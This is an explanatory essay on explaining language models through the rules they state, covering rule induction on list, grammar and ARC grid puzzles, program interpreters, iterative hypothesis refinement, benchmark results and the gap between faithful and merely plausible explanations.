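# Explaining language models through the rules they state

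## What a stated rule is and what it might explain

A stated rule is a rule that a language model writes, in words or in code, to account for a set of examples. A person can read and edit the rule, and a computer can run it on new cases. Stated rules appeal to people who want to know how a language model gets from a question to an answer, because the model's own computation is a vast amount of arithmetic that nobody can understand just by reading it.

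Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-4 puzzles made of number lists, each paired with the list it should turn into. One puzzle included these four pairs:

```
[97, 97, 97, 97]          ->  [97, 97, 97]
[4, 4, 4]                 ->  [4, 4]
[33, 0, 4, 1, 2, 24, 66]  ->  []
[76, 42, 17, 76, 17]      ->  [76, 17]
```

Suppose the next list is [6, 2, 6, 9]. If a model outputs only [6], the reader can mark the answer right or wrong but has nothing to examine between the input and the output. GPT-4 also wrote a rule for this puzzle, which begins "Remove the last occurrence of each unique number from the input list". (A further clause, about numbers that appear more than twice, only repeats this.) A reader can apply this rule by hand. In the fourth pair, it removes the second 76, the only 42 and the second 17, which leaves [76, 17]. In the third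 pair, every number occurs once, so the rule removes them all. Other rules fit the same four pairs, but this one is specific enough to be proved wrong, and a reader who finds a list where it fails can change the wording and try again.

### Models, prompts and interpreters

A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. If the prompt, the text a user supplies, contains a few examples of a task, the model can often handle a new case without retraining. A typical prompt of this kind gives a few English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence to translate. Researchers call this ability in-context learning, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as learning that occurs during inference (while the model is in use). *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) interprets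 it as a form of pattern completion. This fits what the user sees, but it leaves open whether the model completes the pattern using anything like a rule.

In direct answering, a language model receives examples and a new input, and produces an output. In rule induction, the model infers a general rule from particular examples and writes it down. Qiu and colleagues used the prompt "Generate a rule that maps the following inputs to their corresponding outputs." For each list puzzle, they gave GPT-4 eight input-output pairs and held back another eight to test the rule.

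*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) places itself in a tradition, dating from the 1970s, of recovering programs from examples of their inputs and outputs. Language models add a supply of plausible guesses in a general-purpose language such as Python. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) groups the recent studies of this kind together because they make the structure of a task explicit, whereas direct answering relies on implicit prediction.

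A written rule does nothing until something carries it out, and that something is the interpreter. If *h* is the text of the rule, *I* the interpreter and *x* a new input, the predicted output is

*y′ = I(h)(x)*.

The interpreter turns the text *h* into a function, and the function takes *x* and returns an answer. The interpreter has no access to the original examples, so the rule must contain everything that the job requires. For puzzles about an invented language, where the rules were grammar rules, Qiu and colleagues used a parser. The list rules were in English and needed an extra step: a language model translated the sentence into Python, and the computer then ran the Python. A suitable function for the rule above is short:

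```
def fn(numbers):
    return [n for i, n in enumerate(numbers)
            if n in numbers[i+1:]]
```

It keeps a number only if the same number appears again later, so it deletes the last occurrence of each number. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar division of labour for reasoning in general, in which a language model translates sentences into code and a separate engine draws the inferences.

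Qiu and colleagues argued that prompting for rules lets researchers "examine the intermediate operations" and so makes models more interpretable. In their setup, GPT-4 proposes candidate rules, an interpreter tests them on the examples, GPT-4 revises the best one, and the interpreter computes the final answers. Their claim is about this combination of model and interpreter, and it holds there because the operations researchers can inspect are the steps of a program that GPT-4 wrote. It would be a much stronger claim that GPT-4 goes through the same steps when it answers alone. Qiu and colleagues gave a reason for caution about that, since they suspected that some of GPT-4's correct direct answers came about "without using the expected computation".

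### Four questions about one rule

A reader who accepts the modest claim can easily accept the bigger one too, because "does this rule explain the answer?" can mean at least four things.

1. Is the rule right about the task?
2. Did the rule produce this output?
3. Does the rule match how the model answers when it states no rule?
4. Does the rule match the computation inside the model?

Checking whether the rule is right about the task requires only more lists. We run the rule on the eight pairs held back and count the matches. The score doesn't depend on GPT-4, because the same sentence would get the same score if a schoolteacher had written it.

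If a computer ran a stated rule as code to get an output, we know without an experiment that the rule produced the output. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built on this guarantee. A language model translates a question into a mixture of English comments and code, and a deterministic solver, such as a Python interpreter, runs the code to get the answer. The reasoning that produces the answer can still be false. Asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the system correctly answered "True", but it got there through a chain in which Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

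*Logic-LM* (2023), which hands logic problems to a solver in much the same way, describes the reasoning as faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly. But whether the formulation is correct seems to be a separate question from whether the reasoning is faithful, because the solver's answer follows from the formulation it received even when that formulation is wrong. A reader needs that link between formulation and answer to find where a mistake came from.

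The guarantee covers the code that ran. It extends to the English rule only if the translation preserved the rule's meaning, so a careful reader should look at the code. Qiu and colleagues examined the Python programs and found that they often represented the English rules accurately. Lyu and colleagues, in their main experiments, did nothing to force the comments and the code to agree.

Executing the rule also does not explain why the model proposed it. Lyu and colleagues concede this about their own system, calling its translation stage "still opaque". GPT-4 may have compared the lists and generalised, or it may have recalled a similar exercise from its training text. Qiu and colleagues chose artificial puzzles to make recall less likely, but without access to the training data they could not rule it out.

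To test whether the rule matches how the model answers when it states no rule, researchers have to compare the model's direct answers, including its mistakes, with the rule's outputs. A model can also succeed without using any rule. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which tests models on rule-governed text games, raises the possibility that some succeed only by retrieving examples they have already seen. And a rule that is better at the task can be a worse description of the model, because it misdescribes the model wherever the model errs and the rule does not. On the list puzzles, GPT-4's best rules, run as code, scored higher than its direct answers, so the two must have disagreed on some lists.

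Even perfect agreement would not show that the rule matches the model's internal computation. Two programs for the list puzzle can return the same output for every possible list but compute it differently. One goes through the list from the front and keeps each number that recurs later. The other starts from the back and deletes each number the first time that number comes up. Comparing their answers could not tell them apart. For this reason, *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), which asks models to state rules that fit their own classifications, treats success as a necessary but insufficient condition for faithful self-explanation.

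The gap has practical consequences. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a second model built to imitate the first could reproduce its predictions fairly well with a rule that cites race. A judge who read that rule would be misled about what the software computes. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use, when it fitted a race-dependent model to the program's scores and concluded that the program also depended on race.

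### Faithfulness and plausibility

Rudin's example lacks what researchers call faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, because people will act on it.

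Two of their guidelines apply to stated rules. The first is to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility instead. The rule "Remove the last occurrence of each number" is tidily worded, but that is not evidence about GPT-4. The second guideline is to keep correct answers out of these tests too, because an explanation ought to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. A rule's accuracy on unseen examples, the usual score in this field, therefore does not measure faithfulness to the model.

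Jacovi and Goldberg also pointed out that many tests rely on the premise, usually unstated, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Anyone who infers matching computation from matching answers needs a premise like this. The two list programs above show that it is false in general, though it may hold well enough in particular cases. Jacovi and Goldberg recommended asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. Six years later, there is still no agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because each available test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models.

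"Faithful" also has more than one definition. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts an explanation as faithful only if its reasoning is sound as well as true to the model. The Karachi chain fails that definition but can meet Jacovi and Goldberg's. Their narrower sense, accuracy about what the model does, is more useful for stated rules because it separates how good the rule is from how well it is described.

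Some explanations come from a separate method that tries to account for a finished model's answer. Other systems are interpretable by design, meaning that a person can read the procedure that computes the answer. Rudin argues for the second approach wherever the stakes are high. One of Rudin's examples predicts rearrest using three if-then rules about age and past crimes, and it is as accurate as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify. They point to attention, the mechanism by which a network weights the words it has read. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

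*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) turns the claim into two checkable conditions. The variables that an explanation names must be part of the computation that produces the output, and the explanation must predict what happens when someone changes them. A stated rule that runs as code does well by this standard as an explanation of the program's output. If someone changes the function to delete first occurrences, anyone can work out the new answer before running it. In effect, GPT-4 has written a small interpretable model of the kind Rudin recommends. But the rule has met neither condition as an explanation of GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 produced the rule as text, and someone would still have to show that the network uses anything like it when it answers directly.

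### Executed rules and chains of thought

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Like a stated rule, it is readable text from the model itself, and many researchers treat it as a view of the model's workings. Barez and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought do so. But nothing executes the steps, and no mechanism forces the answer to follow from them.

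Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12. A model may write that the longest side is 16 instead of 13, then add 13 to the other two sides without comment and get the correct perimeter of 30. Some computation that the chain does not record has corrected the error. If the steps had been code, the program would have used 16 and printed 33.

Chains of thought can still affect the answer, because a model takes in its own earlier text as it writes. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) found that in some models the steps often change the answer, while in others they mostly rationalise one already fixed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that critics have been too quick to call a chain unfaithful when it is merely incomplete. Either way, researchers have to measure the link between chain and answer in each model.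 The same applies to a stated rule whenever no program runs it. If GPT-4 writes its sentence about last occurrences and then produces the next list itself, the sentence may have guided the answer or may only accompany it.

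## How a model proposes a rule and a program tests it

The first rule a language model proposes is often wrong, and running it on the examples can reveal the mistake. Qiu and colleagues built this check into a loop they call iterative hypothesis refinement, where a "hypothesis" is a stated rule.

### The loop

Write *N* for the number of rules in each round and *T* for the maximum number of rounds.

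1. GPT-4 reads the seen examples and writes *N* rules.
2. An interpreter turns each rule into something a computer can run.
3. The computer runs each rule on every seen example and scores it by the share of outputs it gets right.
4. The rule with the highest score survives.
5. If the surviving rule gets every seen example right, the loop stops. Otherwise GPT-4 receives the rule, together with the examples it failed on, and writes *N* new ones.

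The loop also stops after *T* rounds, even if the best rule still makes errors. Qiu and colleagues tried one and three rounds, with one and five rules per round. To get five different rules from the same prompt, they raised the model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random.

The score in step 3 is

*s(h) = (1/|S|) Σ 1[I(h)(x) = y]*

where *S* is the set of seen examples, |*S*| is their number, and the sum runs over every pair (*x*, *y*) in *S*. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the rule's output matches the correct output and 0 when it doesn't. A near miss earns nothing, so a list with one wrong number scores the same as complete nonsense.

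Suppose the seen examples are the four list pairs from the previous section (the full puzzle has eight), and GPT-4 proposes two rules.

| Input | Correct output | "Drop the last element" | "Remove the last occurrence of each number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [97, 97, 97, 97] | [97, 97, 97] | [97, 97, 97] | [97, 97, 97] |
| [4, 4, 4] | [4, 4] | [4, 4] | [4, 4] |
| [33, 0, 4, 1, 2, 24, 66] | [] | [33, 0, 4, 1, 2, 24] | [] |
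| [76, 42, 17, 76, 17] | [76, 17] | [76, 42, 17, 76] | [76, 17] |
| **Score** | | 2/4 = 0.5 | 4/4 = 1 |

The first two lists repeat a single number, so both rules give the right answer there. Only the second rule gives the right answer on the other two lists, so the loop keeps that rule and stops.

The previous section gave Python for this rule that reads the list from the front. This version reads it from the back:

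```
def fn(numbers):
    found, kept = set(), []
    for n in reversed(numbers):
        if n in found:
            kept.append(n)
        found.add(n)
    return kept[::-1]
```

On [76, 42, 17, 76, 17], the function starts from the right and processes 17 first. Since this is the first 17, the function records the number and leaves it out of `kept`. It does the same with 76. It then keeps the next 17, leaves out 42, and keeps the other 76. `kept` now holds [17, 76], and the last line reverses it to give [76, 17].

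If GPT-4 had proposed only "drop the last element", the loop would have continued. The follow-up prompt quotes the rule, adds "This rule does not work for the following examples", and lists each failure with the expected and actual outputs. It would show that the rule turned the third list into six numbers when the answer was an empty list. This is much more useful than a score of 0.5 alone, because it shows what kind of list the rule gets wrong. But GPT-4 tended to patch the old rule with an exception instead of looking for a new one, and the loop failed when the first idea was completely wrong.

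### Raw accuracy and task accuracy

The loop picks its rule using the seen examples, so the final grade has to come from the unseen ones. For each task *k*, let *a*ₖ be the share of unseen examples that come out right. Over *K* tasks,

*raw accuracy = (1/K) Σ aₖ*

*task accuracy = (1/K) Σ 1[aₖ = 1]*

Suppose a method is tested on two list puzzles with eight unseen examples each, and it gets all eight right on one and six on the other. Its raw accuracy is 87.5%, but its task accuracy is 50%.

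Qiu and colleagues think task accuracy is the better estimate of whether a model has induced the rule, because anyone who has the rule should get every example right. This seems reasonable, but it favours the loop. A program applies one rule to all the unseen examples, so if it gets one right, it tends to get the others right too. When GPT-4 answers directly, it handles each example separately, and one mistake fails the whole task.

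### Four kinds of puzzle

Qiu and colleagues used four datasets, and a rule takes a different form in each.

| Dataset | What the task asks | Tasks | Seen / unseen examples per task | Form of the rule | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | Which objects switch on a light? | 100 | 6 / 4 | A label for each object | A function that checks the objects present against the labels |
| MiniSCAN | Translate invented commands into sequences of colours | 100 | 14 / 10 | Grammar rules | A parser |
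| List Functions | Turn one list of numbers into another | 250 | 8 / 8 | English | Python, translated from the English |
| MiniARC | Transform a 5×5 grid of colours | 130 | 3 / 3 | English | Python, translated from the English |

An ACRE rule is little more than a table. It might label a blue rubber sphere "on" and a red metal cube "off", and it can also label an object "undetermined" if the examples do not settle the matter. MiniSCAN rules look like this:

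```
siun         ->  BLUE
##A mcneilt  ->  ##A ##A ##A
```

Here `##A` stands for any phrase. The word "mcneilt" means that the phrase before it should appear three times, so "siun mcneilt" becomes BLUE BLUE BLUE. Each rule also has a number that determines which one the parser tries first.

MiniARC is a version, with smaller grids, of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that the researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Qiu and colleagues left out 19 of the original 149 MiniARC tasks because they depend heavily on matching one specific shape to another, which is hard to describe in general terms. Their selection therefore favours tasks for which someone could write a rule.

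### What the loop gained

On all four datasets, GPT-4 had higher task accuracy with the interpreter, using three rounds of five rules, than when it answered directly. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Task accuracy: direct answering | Task accuracy: loop | Raw accuracy: direct answering | Raw accuracy: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 28.0 | 59.0 | 64.0 | 82.5 |
| MiniSCAN | 0.0 | 85.0 | 61.7 | 93.3 |
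| List Functions | 39.6 | 61.2 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| MiniARC | 13.8 | 14.6 | 33.1 | 18.7 |

On MiniARC, proposing and testing rules solves only one more task than direct answering, 19 out of 130 against 18. Direct answering has much higher raw accuracy, because it gets many individual grids right in tasks it does not fully solve. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining tasks still rely on pattern matching, which may suit direct answering better.

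Direct answering got no MiniSCAN task entirely right, though it translated 61.7% of the commands correctly. If each answer had been independently correct at that rate, fewer than one task in 100 would have had all ten right. The 100 tasks also reuse one set of examples with different invented words, so a single command that GPT-4 always got wrong would have been enough to make every task fail. Raw accuracy is the fairer comparison, and the loop's is still more than 30 points higher.

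The same calculation gives a different result for List Functions. If each answer had an independent 65.1% chance of being right, about 3% of tasks would be perfect, yet GPT-4's direct answers were perfect on 39.6%. Its correct answers were concentrated in certain tasks, as we would expect if GPT-4 had worked out some tasks and not others. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that direct answering uses anything like a rule.

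Most of the gain on List Functions came from testing the rules. With one rule and no refinement, task accuracy was 42.4%, barely above direct answering, and raw accuracy was 51.6%, well below direct answering. Merely asking GPT-4 to state a rule therefore made its average answer worse. Choosing the best of five rules raised task accuracy to 52.4%, refining a single rule over three rounds raised it to 52.8%, and doing both raised it to 61.2%. Extra samples help only if there is a way to tell the good ones from the bad, and taking a majority vote over five direct answers did not help (38.0%).

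Qiu and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, since the loop has a code runner or parser and direct answering does not. On MiniSCAN, the loop cost less than direct answering (4.5 cents per task against 7.9) because one set of grammar rules serves all ten unseen commands. On MiniARC, it cost almost six times as much as direct answering.

The loop also needs a model that can propose good rules. On List Functions, the loop raised the task accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, from 27.6% to 35.6%, but lowered its raw accuracy from 55.1% to 42.2%. The results for Anthropic's Claude 2 were similar. Meta's LLaMA 2 improved only on ACRE.

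### Longer lists and larger grids

The value of a rule should show on inputs unlike the ones it came from. Qiu and colleagues kept the seen examples fixed and tested on longer lists and larger grids. Direct answering lost a lot of accuracy, and the stated rules lost less on every measure except task accuracy on MiniARC. Direct answering still had higher raw accuracy on MiniARC, but by a smaller margin.

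Running code should give this result for lists, because a correct function works at any length. The function above, for example, handles fifty numbers exactly as it handles five. Grid rules are more likely to depend on size. GPT-4 wrote one MiniARC rule that copies values from the first row to the third and fourth positions of the fourth row, which has no obvious meaning on a bigger grid. This may explain the exception, though Qiu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

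They took the smaller drop as a sign that the model "likely solves the task using generalizable operations". But the operations that generalised were in the Python functions. GPT-4's direct answers to the same longer inputs got much worse, which is a reason to doubt that it followed the same procedure as the functions when it answered without them.

### Words first, then code

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) developed a similar method at about the same time and tried it on full ARC puzzles, whose grids can be as large as 30×30. People find many of these puzzles easy. *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021) gave 40 of them to volunteers, and an average of 83.8% of participants solved each one within three attempts.

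For each puzzle, GPT-4 first writes 64 hypotheses in English, then condenses them into eight. It writes eight Python programs for each of these hypotheses, and the computer runs all 64 programs on the seen examples. If none passes every example, GPT-4 receives the error messages and wrong outputs and revises the programs, for up to three rounds. The answer comes from a program that passes every example or, if there is none, from the program that passes the most. The condensing step is meant to save money, since testing one hypothesis could cost up to $1.50 and testing all 64 could cost nearly $100 per puzzle.

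Wang and colleagues compared this method with answering directly and with a version in which GPT-4 writes programs directly. On the easier datasets, they tested every hypothesis without condensing them.

| Accuracy (%) | ARC (100 tasks) | 1D-ARC, one-row grids (108) | List Functions (100) | SyGuS, text editing (89) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 17 | 39.6 | 31 | – |
| Programs only | 23 | 61.1 | 59 | 94.3 |
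| Words, then programs | 30 | 73.1 | 69 | 94.3 |

Writing programs helps wherever there is a comparison, and writing words first helps on three datasets out of four. The SyGuS tasks are the sort of thing a spreadsheet can fill in automatically, such as reformatting names, and there GPT-4 did just as well without the English. (The SyGuS score counts programs that fit the given examples, with none held back.)

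Revising the code also raised accuracy on ARC, from 24% with no feedback to 28% after one round and 30% after three. Without programs, GPT-4 reached only 19%, even when given human-written descriptions.

The method could fail at proposing a rule or at turning it into a program. GPT-4 proposed 64 hypotheses for each of 100 ARC tasks, and human annotators found a correct one for only 49 tasks. Given those correct hypotheses, GPT-4 wrote working programs for 33 of the 49 tasks. Even with human-written descriptions of the rules, the method solved only 45% of the tasks. An older program that searches combinations of hand-designed grid operations, without a language model, solved 43% of the same tasks.

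In Qiu and colleagues' loop, GPT-4 translates the English rule into Python without seeing the examples, whereas in Hypothesis Search it sees them while writing the program. It can therefore use the examples to fill gaps in a vague hypothesis and still write a correct program. One condensed hypothesis says to take the coloured shapes and "expand or duplicate them according to the specified pattern", without saying what the pattern is, and GPT-4 still wrote a program that solved the puzzle. Two of the 30 ARC tasks that Hypothesis Search solved had no correct hypothesis among the original 64. When a program fails, GPT-4 revises the code but not the English. In Hypothesis Search, the program is therefore better treated as the stated rule, and the English as a hint that helped to find it.

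It isn't clear how much the English hint helps. When Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 state its list rules directly in Python, task accuracy rose slightly, from 61.2% to 65.6%, but accuracy fell ten points when Wang and colleagues removed the English. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues sampled 64 ideas and Qiu and colleagues only five per round, and English may produce more variety when more ideas are sampled. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) finds that human behaviour on such tasks fits best with step-by-step probabilistic reasoning over a mixture of natural language and program code, which is some evidence that people use both.

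Two early variants kept the rule in words and did not run it as code. In instruction induction, Honovich and colleagues had models infer an instruction from examples. Qiu and colleagues note that each instruction covered a whole dataset and that the tasks were simple, such as making a word plural. Zhu and colleagues' Hypotheses-to-Theories, from 2023, collects many small rules. A model proposes rules while it works through training questions. The method keeps the rules that appear often and lead to correct answers, then puts this library in the model's prompt for new questions.

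### Rule and program search since 2023

The models in these experiments are now several generations old. On list puzzles, *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) found that hypothesis search performs about as well as people do. It was still limited by the quality of the hypotheses and the effort of repairing programs, much as Wang and colleagues had found. *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) applied the loop to scientific tasks with the same settings, five rules and up to three rounds. It also stopped the loop early if refinement lowered the score, because weaker models could make their own rules worse.

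Much of the recent work uses ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. One approach is to search more. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) describes a system called SOAR that generates 6,000 programs per task. At every model size tested, it did better when half of those were new programs and half were refinements of promising ones than when all 6,000 were new. Qiu and colleagues had found the same pattern on List Functions with a few rules per round. More search brings diminishing returns, because accuracy grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of search, and the model's own ability limits how high it can go. SOAR tries to raise that limit by training the model on the results of its own searches. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs an annual contest on these puzzles, gives SOAR's best ARC-AGI-1 score as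 52%.

It is still unclear whether models should state rules in English or in code. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a system by Jeremy Berman that first evolved Python functions and later switched to English instructions. With xAI's Grok-4, the English version scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Another system, which searches over programs, scored 77.1% and 26.0%. The gap is small and the two systems differ in other ways, so I would not conclude that English works better.

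In some systems, the language model does much less. In *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), it writes only the first batch of programs. A genetic algorithm then alters and recombines programs, keeping the ones that score well. The resulting rule is still readable code, but it may be code that no language model wrote, in which case it would be odd to treat it as the model's explanation of anything.

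Other recent work lets the system choose its own examples. In the list puzzle, asking for the output of [6, 2, 6, 9] would distinguish the two candidate rules, since one gives [6, 2, 6] and the other gives [6], whereas both give [5] for [5, 5]. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* uses the language model as a source of prior probabilities over programs, updates those probabilities as outputs come in, and picks the next input based on how much information it should yield. On CodeARC, a benchmark of hidden programs, this raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model working alone, with up to 10.5 fewer examples.

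ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, turns the puzzles into games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The seen examples are everything that has happened in the game so far. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes Retrodict, an agent that must check a proposed rule against its recorded history before acting on it, and Tycho, which can build a runnable model of the game and try to falsify it. Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games, at a cost of $2,986. *Schema* (2026) uses a similar check when it repairs a program that describes an unknown environment, replaying the full history so that a fix for one unexpected result does not break something the program already got right.

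*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) established that people without training can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2, since at least two volunteers solved each one. The winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24.03%. In December 2026, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen had won that year's contest with 91.25% and that four teams had passed 85%.

We cannot tell from these scores how much stating rules contributes, because systems that never state one compete on the same puzzles. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe the 2025 winner, NVARC, as purely neural. Their own system uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that fit the examples, and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with NVARC, it reached 31.53%, more than NVARC's winning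 score, which suggests the two approaches solve partly different puzzles.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading 2026 entries that does write programs. It scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard using an openly available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Several agents write and test transformation programs separately, as in the 2023 methods. Another component then inspects their solutions and can revise the output grids directly. When it does, the submitted grid may no longer match what any of the programs produced, and reading the programs will not fully explain the answer.

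## Who carries out the rule: a program or the model

A stated rule explains an output only if the interpreter, meaning the program or model that applies the rule, follows it as written. Qiu and colleagues note that different interpreters can apply the same rule differently. A parser or a Python program takes the same steps every time, and a reader can check them, but a language model told to follow the rule can depart from it without any sign that it has done so.

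### Parsers and translated programs

The MiniSCAN parser leaves the least room for interpretation, because the meaning of its notation was settled before GPT-4 wrote anything in it. Suppose a grammar contains these rules:

```
siun          ->  BLUE
dax           ->  RED
##A mcneilt   ->  ##A ##A ##A
##A kiki ##B  ->  ##B ##A
```

The command "siun kiki dax mcneilt" has two readings. If the parser first splits the command at "kiki", then "dax mcneilt" becomes RED RED RED and the output is RED RED RED BLUE. If it first applies "mcneilt" to everything before that word, the output is RED BLUE RED BLUE RED BLUE. GPT-4 gives each rule a priority number that determines which reading applies, so a reader who has the rules and the priorities can work out the output. But the notation can express only what its designers provided for. It cannot describe removing the last occurrence of a number from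 a list, for example.

English can describe almost anything, but it is less exact. For one list puzzle, GPT-4's first rule was "Remove the value 2 from the input list." Here are two reasonable translations:

```
def remove_every_2(numbers):
    return [n for n in numbers if n != 2]

def remove_one_2(numbers):
    kept = list(numbers)
    if 2 in kept:
        kept.remove(2)      # deletes only the first 2
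    return kept
```

Both programs turn [7, 2, 5] into [7, 5]. Given [2, 7, 2], the first returns [7] and the second returns [7, 2]. If no seen example contains more than one 2, the two programs get the same score, so the loop cannot detect the difference. The code is the rule that ran. The sentence describes that rule, but someone who has only the sentence cannot tell what will happen to a list with two 2s.

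Translating an explanation into code seems fairly reliable when the translator sees only the explanation's words. In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash turn other models' explanations of arithmetic puzzles into Python. They checked 100 of the translations by hand and judged 96 faithful, though they were lenient when an explanation gave no clear rule, accepting any translation that reproduced the model's answer.

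In Hypothesis Search, the model that translates the English rule into a program also sees the examples, so the program can be more accurate than the rule. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* measured how often this happens on list puzzles. When the English hypotheses included a correct rule both before and after condensing, the final program got the test list right in 95.9% of trials. When they included none at either stage, it still did so in 37.0%. The second figure is uncertain because some programs may have got that one list right by luck, and because a language model judged which hypotheses were correct. Even so, anyone who read only the English in those trials would have been misled about how the program reached the correct answer. Having the model state its rule in Python, as Qiu and colleagues also tried, avoids this problem.

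### Code that asks a model

Some rules contain a test that is hard to write as code. A rule for sorting messages might depend on whether a message is polite, and the obvious program asks a language model:

```
def fn(message):
    if ask_model("Is this message polite?", message):
        return "answer today"
    return "send to a manager"
```

The code shows what happens to polite and impolite messages, but not why a particular message counts as polite. A reader therefore cannot work out the result for a new message, or predict whether adding "please" would change it. Replacing the model with a newer version could change the function's results even if the code stays the same. If most of the difficulty lies in judging politeness, the program explains very little of the output. A fixed list of polite words would make the function predictable, but it would also treat rude messages such as "Please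 get lost" as polite.

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) uses both a program and a language model to label models' answers as refusals or not. The program checks for 48 phrases such as "I cannot" and labels the clear cases. If an answer contains one of these phrases but also has a lot of other content, the language model labels it instead. A reader can trace the program's labels to the presence or absence of a phrase, but has only the model's verdict for the rest.

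### GPT-4 as the interpreter of its own rules

Qiu and colleagues also had GPT-4 apply the rules itself, without a program. They showed it each rule it had produced in the loop, along with a new input, and asked for the output. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Raw accuracy: program | Raw accuracy: GPT-4 | Task accuracy: program | Task accuracy: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 82.5 | 77.8 | 59.0 | 47.0 |
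| MiniSCAN | 93.3 | 67.6 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| List Functions | 71.2 | 65.8 | 61.2 | 50.0 |
| MiniARC | 18.7 | 10.8 | 14.6 | 5.4 |

GPT-4 did worse than the program on every dataset, and on MiniSCAN task accuracy fell from 85% with the program to zero with GPT-4. As with direct answering, one mistake fails a whole task, so the zero overstates the failure. The drop in raw accuracy is more informative because it means that GPT-4 and the program gave different outputs for at least a quarter of the commands, although they used the same rules. Giving GPT-4 its own grammar raised its raw accuracy only about six points over direct answering.

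Asking GPT-4 to think step by step did not help on MiniSCAN (65.5%), and neither did a majority vote over several answers (67.5%). Claude 2's MiniSCAN rules also scored lower when Claude 2 applied them (4.0%) than when the parser did (41.2%).

A poor interpreter also harms the search for rules. In a version of the loop where GPT-4 checked its own proposals, without a parser or code runner, raw accuracy on MiniSCAN was 46.3%, worse than direct answering.

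Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "fail to understand their proposed rules". They acknowledge that earlier work had found models weak at symbolic tasks, and they do not expect a model to match a symbolic interpreter. But they think the gaps are too large to dismiss for these reasons, because people who work out a rule can normally use it.

That comparison with people rests on intuition, because the people in their studies wrote and compared rules but did not apply them. The loop had also selected rules by how well the program could run them, which favours rules that suit a program. Failing to carry out a procedure is also weak evidence of failing to understand it, since people who understand long division still make mistakes, especially on long numbers.

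### Slips and long procedures

A model can write a correct algorithm and then make errors when it tracks the algorithm's variables from step to step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this pattern the knowing-doing gap. It also occurs on ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles, where models sometimes state the right rule but produce the wrong grid.

A small error rate is enough to ruin a long procedure. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent and never corrected, it completes *t* steps without an error with probability *pᵗ*. The length *H* at which its chance of success has fallen to *s* is therefore

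*H = ln s / ln p*.

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it can manage about 693.

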